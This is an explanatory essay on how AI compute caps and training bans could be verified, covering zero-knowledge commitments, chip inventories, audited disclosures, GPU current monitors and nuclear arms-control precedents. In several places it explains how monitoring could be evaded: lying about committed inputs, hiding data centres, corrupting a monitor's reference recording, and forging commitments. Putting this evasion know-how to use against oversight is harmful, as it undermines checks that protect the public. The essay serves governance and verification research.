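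If the total were 110, the difference would be −10. The arithmetic wraps round at a huge number q, so −10 becomes q − 10. That number doesn't fit in seven binary digits, so the developers couldn't make a valid proof.

The developers could avoid the joint computation by publishing the total, 95, and a + b + c, which anyone can check against the product in step 2. But each developer could then subtract its own figure from the total to find what the other two used together. Regular reports would reveal more. If the next total is 98 and A's own figure hasn't changed, A knows that B and C's combined use grew by 3. If A also knows that C opened no new data centre, it can guess that the growth was B's.

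### Making the cap enforceable

A failed proof in step 4 shows that the group is over the cap, but not which developer should cut back. Any developer can also block the proof by refusing to take part. No developer can be held responsible unless the agreement gives each one its own allowance.

Suppose developers A, B and C start with allowances of 33, 33 and 34 units. These are public, so each developer could prove on its own that it is within its allowance. But B needs 45 units and C needs only 20, so B buys 12 from C. B and C publish a signed commitment to the number 12, which keeps the number hidden. Everyone then multiplies the commitment to B's allowance by this new commitment, and divides the commitment to C's allowance by it. B gains exactly what C loses, whatever the hidden number is, so the allowances still add up to 100.

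| | Starting allowance | After the trade | Compute used | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 33 | 30 | 3 |
| B | 33 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| C | 34 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 95 | 5 |

Each developer then proves that its own margin isn't negative, which takes milliseconds and needs no help from the others. A developer that can't produce the proof is in breach. The drawback is that everyone can see that B and C made a trade, and B and C each know its size. C therefore learns that B wanted 12 more units, which B might have preferred to hide.

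As in the earlier examples, every proof still passes if B used 60 units but committed to 45, or if it has a second data centre that it never declared. The commitment does prevent B from changing its figure later. If a whistleblower produces B's electricity bills, inspectors can demand that B open the commitment, and the 45 inside will be on record as a false statement. But without such outside evidence, the proofs give no protection against a party that lies about its inputs.

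### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to get such evidence about data centres that use thousands of AI chips for months. They based the list on published research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | What it would do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record what each chip does, for confidential analysis | Gives the most detail | Rivals may not trust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
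| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Measure power use, for example, to check that declared work accounts for all of a data centre's activity | Can be added to existing chips | Probably needs a trusted cluster to re-run declared work |
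| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent answers | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | One state may be able to do it alone | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

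Baker and colleagues argue that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, so using several would provide backup if some failed. If each of the six layers had an independent 40% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 95% of the time. But the three layers that rely on people probably aren't fully independent, because a secret project with a small, loyal staff would weaken all three at once. If those three together had only a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance for all six would fall to 87%.

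The personnel layers need relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The missing technology includes taps and sensors that both sides have examined, tamper-proof server enclosures, and a way to tell from network traffic that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

They also warn that verification can expose secrets or concentrate power. A chip that reports its activity to an inspector might also let the inspector switch it off, for example, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

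Two pilots are under way. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is testing network taps and the re-running of recorded work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed*. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This should produce more believable evidence than developers testing their own devices.

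### Finding compute that nobody declared

A company could use hidden compute to break rules other than a compute cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company required to use safeguards, such as monitoring its models, could switch those safeguards off on machines that auditors don't know about. Nearly every proposed limit on AI therefore needs a full inventory of chips.

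One way to build the inventory is to track AI chips from the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the number of operations in a training run and verify the limit by tracking AI chips.

The inventory would have to be very accurate. Suppose sales records show that a country received a million H100s, and its declarations and scrapped chips account for 980,000. The missing 20,000 chips, 2% of the total, might be bookkeeping errors. But Shavit estimates that a training run of 10²⁵ operations occupies 314 H100s for a year. At that rate, 20,000 chips could perform more than 6 × 10²⁶ operations a year, enough to train about 17 models the size of the largest Llama 3.1. A small percentage error therefore matters much more for a limit on individual training runs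 than for a cap on a country's total compute.

### Disclosures that auditors check

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants companies to start with regular audited reports on how they use their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the user, the type of chip and, depending on the job, the model and data.
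2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and estimates how much capacity was idle.
3. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable.
4. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category.
5. An independent auditor verifies the report.

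In their invented example, a company uses 66% of its compute for work on capabilities at first and 20% after it agrees to slow down, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. In a post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They add that a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and that they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

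Dean and Larsen say the basic audit wouldn't withstand companies with strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. The audit is still a proposal, so this forecast is much weaker evidence than a measured error rate. The effect of the error also depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the capabilities figure, a reported 15% could really be 15.9%. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, a reported 15% could really be 21%, which is 40% above the cap. For the three developers, a reported 95 could really be 100.7 with a 6% error, so they would have to aim below the cap.

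A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also doesn't cap the amount. A company that doubles its number of chips can double the compute it uses for this research and still report 15%.

The reports would be public, so rivals would learn a good deal from them, but cryptography could reduce this leak. Let T be a company's total compute and K its compute for capabilities. The rule K ≤ 0.15T is the same as 15T − 100K ≥ 0, and anyone can calculate a commitment to 15T − 100K from commitments to T and K. For B, with T = 45 and K = 6, the result is 75, and B could use a range proof to show that it is at least zero without revealing T or K.

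The proof can't show that someone sorted the jobs correctly. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities research is hard to define and has many borderline cases. An auditor would have to read the logs, so at least that step needs a trusted inspector. Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry legal liability, first under California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and later through financial disclosures. That might work for companies in one country, but a state can't take a rival state to court over its accounts in the same way.

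### Measuring the current a chip draws

A sensor outside the chip provides evidence independent of the operator's records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current going into a GPU with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and detects changes in current without touching the circuit. The recordings lasted 23.4 hours and covered idle time, inference and training.

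In this test, the rule allowed idling and inference but banned training. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work and used it to flag anything that looked different, so an inspector wouldn't need examples of the forbidden work. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training Kimpson had disguised in five ways. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes in one set of disguised runs, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

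Catching 188 out of 188 episodes is good evidence, though a monitor that missed 1.6% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all. False alarms could be a bigger problem. If each chip's monitor raised one every 8.8 hours, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. The real rate could be very different, since Kimpson's figure comes from a single alarm, but inspectors would still need a way to combine readings or check alarms automatically.

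The monitor's reliability depends on the reference recording of permitted work. Omissions from the recording are obvious because they cause false alarms. When the recording contained no idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A corrupted recording is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed. If the operator runs training while the inspector records the permitted work, the monitor may later miss hidden training and still raise no alarms on permitted work. The reference warhead in an arms inspection has the same weakness. An inspector would have to supervise the recording closely, perhaps by choosing the model and prompts and re-running some of the answers.

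The monitor also gives only a yes-or-no result about what kind of work a chip is doing. It doesn't count units of training, so by itself it couldn't show that B used 45 units rather than 60.

### Verifying inference only, or training too

A ban on training is simpler to check than a limit on it, because every developer's permitted figure is zero. There are no private numbers to add up, and each developer can be checked separately. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes *inference-only verification*, which shows that monitored compute runs only permitted models, from *training verification*, which shows that training follows agreed rules. Training verification is arguably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

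Some planners would begin by verifying inference. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan in which the United States and China declare their computing infrastructure and then temporarily pause all new training runs, probably through inference-only verification. Cankaya also thinks it makes sense to start with inference and to audit finished models until checks on training are ready. Tools for verifying inference are further along than those for training. FlashProve can already prove single answers from a very large model, but nobody has proved a full training step for one.

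Some of the objections to relying on this are technical. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so it is hard to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concluded the existing prototypes would probably be ineffective, although its author later thought stronger versions were feasible at short notice.

Lui argues against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but doesn't call for dropping it. This seems right. A pause has to end eventually, and governments that can verify only a complete ban would then have to choose between extending it and letting unverified training resume. During the pause, they would also have to stop small and harmless training runs, including those for safety research, which makes the pause more burdensome and probably shorter.

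David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that none of the verification tools is ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, and the treaty would cost much less because companies could go on serving customers.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

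On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments. It describes three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These correspond roughly to human inspection, cryptographic evidence, and monitoring through chips and data centres. In 2025, the United Nations advisers had similarly divided verification methods into audits, software and hardware, with whistleblower protection as a fourth category.

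Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. They also look at how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiments, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together at a nuclear test site. A joint project on AI verification might start with a device simple enough for both sides to take apart, such as a network tap.

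Official progress has been slower. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the US and China agreed at the presidents' May 2026 summit in Beijing to hold government talks on AI. Beijing announced the agreement as a formal outcome, but Washington had issued no matching statement when the article appeared. Hendrix (2026) reported in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* that the presidents planned to meet again in late September.

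Even if the talks make progress, unrelated events could stop them. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that China suspended several military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan in 2022. A verification scheme that needs both governments to cooperate every month, like the joint proof in step 4, would be vulnerable to such a break. Commitments that each side publishes alone would leave a record that the two sides could use to finish the checks later.

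### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so someone had to visit the site, but inspectors could also use a visit to spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

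Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. A government can calculate its chance of detecting a secret test, but it must still judge whether that chance is high enough. For example, if five of the 50 suspicious tremors in a year were secret tests, three random inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance.

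AI negotiators would face the same choice about the 6% error in compute disclosures, or the 2% of chips missing from an inventory. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, at home and abroad, and that good verification requires governments to avoid worst-case thinking. If a government assumes its rival will turn any undetected chips into a decisive weapon, it will never find a verification scheme accurate enough.

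Panda and McKeon also distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification that AI proposals often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear material stays civilian, while arms control treaties let countries check each other's weapons. If a government required audited compute disclosures from its own companies, they would fit the agency's model fairly well. A compute cap between the United States and China would be arms control, and each government might be helping its companies cheat.

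The historical record of nuclear arms control verification is encouraging but has gaps. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest system for verifying each of nonproliferation, American and Russian arms limits, and test bans. But these systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. If there were three, a system that detects only 37% of violations would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. The record also omits any violations that nobody discovered.

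Earlier, weaker inspection systems focused on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker concludes that states should now develop ways to inspect AI chips that preserve privacy, and build a limited verification system that they can expand quickly once they have the political will. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

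Verifying a compute limit differs from verifying limits on nuclear weapons in several ways. The test-ban system can detect explosions with about 300 sensor stations because sound waves and particles travel far from the test. A training run emits no signal that can be detected from so far away, so sensors have to be close to the chips. Shutting down a data centre also doesn't destroy a model the way dismantling destroys a missile, because a copy of the weights can survive on a few disks.

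More fundamentally, Daley argues that some nuclear treaties worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. But if a lead in AI could become permanent, the country in front would have little reason to accept limits. Daley therefore considers a more modest agreement, in which both countries would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, but wouldn't cap the runs. Advance notice would make surprises less harmful, though a country that expects its lead to last would still prefer to keep its plans secret.

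He also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Evidence that reassures one side may reveal the other's weaknesses, and as AI gets better at analysing the evidence, it will detect more violations and also infer more secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs help by limiting what the rival can infer from a declared figure. They help much less with coverage, because a search for hidden data centres has to include places that may contain other secrets.

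### Commitments that have to last for years

An agreement might run for a decade, and each committed number has to stay secret and unchangeable for as long as someone might rely on it. A Pedersen commitment keeps the number secret permanently, but keeps it fixed only as long as nobody can work out which power of g equals h.

Suppose B discovers that h = g³. Then a commitment to x with random number r is g to the power x + 3r. B can commit to 60 with r = 695 and later open the same commitment as 45 with r = 700, because 60 + 3 × 695 and 45 + 3 × 700 both equal 2,145. B could also make valid-looking proofs of false statements, including a proof that its margin isn't negative when it is.

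No commitment can both hide a number perfectly and fix it permanently. If even an observer with unlimited computing power can't tell which number is inside, the commitment must be consistent with every possible number, so an owner with the same power could open it as any of them. A Pedersen commitment is of this kind. Other schemes fix the number permanently but reveal it if someone solves the mathematical problem that protects it. For a compute cap, a Pedersen commitment is probably safer for the developers' secrets but weaker as evidence.

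A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm, from 1994, to quickly work out how to write h as a power of g. The algorithm would also break RSA, a standard used in online finance. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist such computers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to finish moving to it by 2035, when a ten-year agreement signed in 2027 would still be running.

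An ordinary computer can also break a cryptographic scheme. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of SIKE, a candidate for the American post-quantum standards, in about an hour on one processor core. Cryptographers had studied the underlying method for more than ten years.

Hash commitments look safer than Pedersen commitments, since one of the post-quantum standards is built on hash functions, but they can't be added together without being opened. Lattice-based commitments, which use the mathematics behind other post-quantum standards, can be added unopened but are larger. Parties with older commitments could publish new ones and prove that the numbers match, but they would have to do this before anyone breaks the old scheme. After that, a dishonest party could match its old commitment to any number.

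Each side may also suspect the other of knowing an unpublished weakness in the hash function. Perry's design for warhead records reduces this worry by combining an American hash function with a Russian one.
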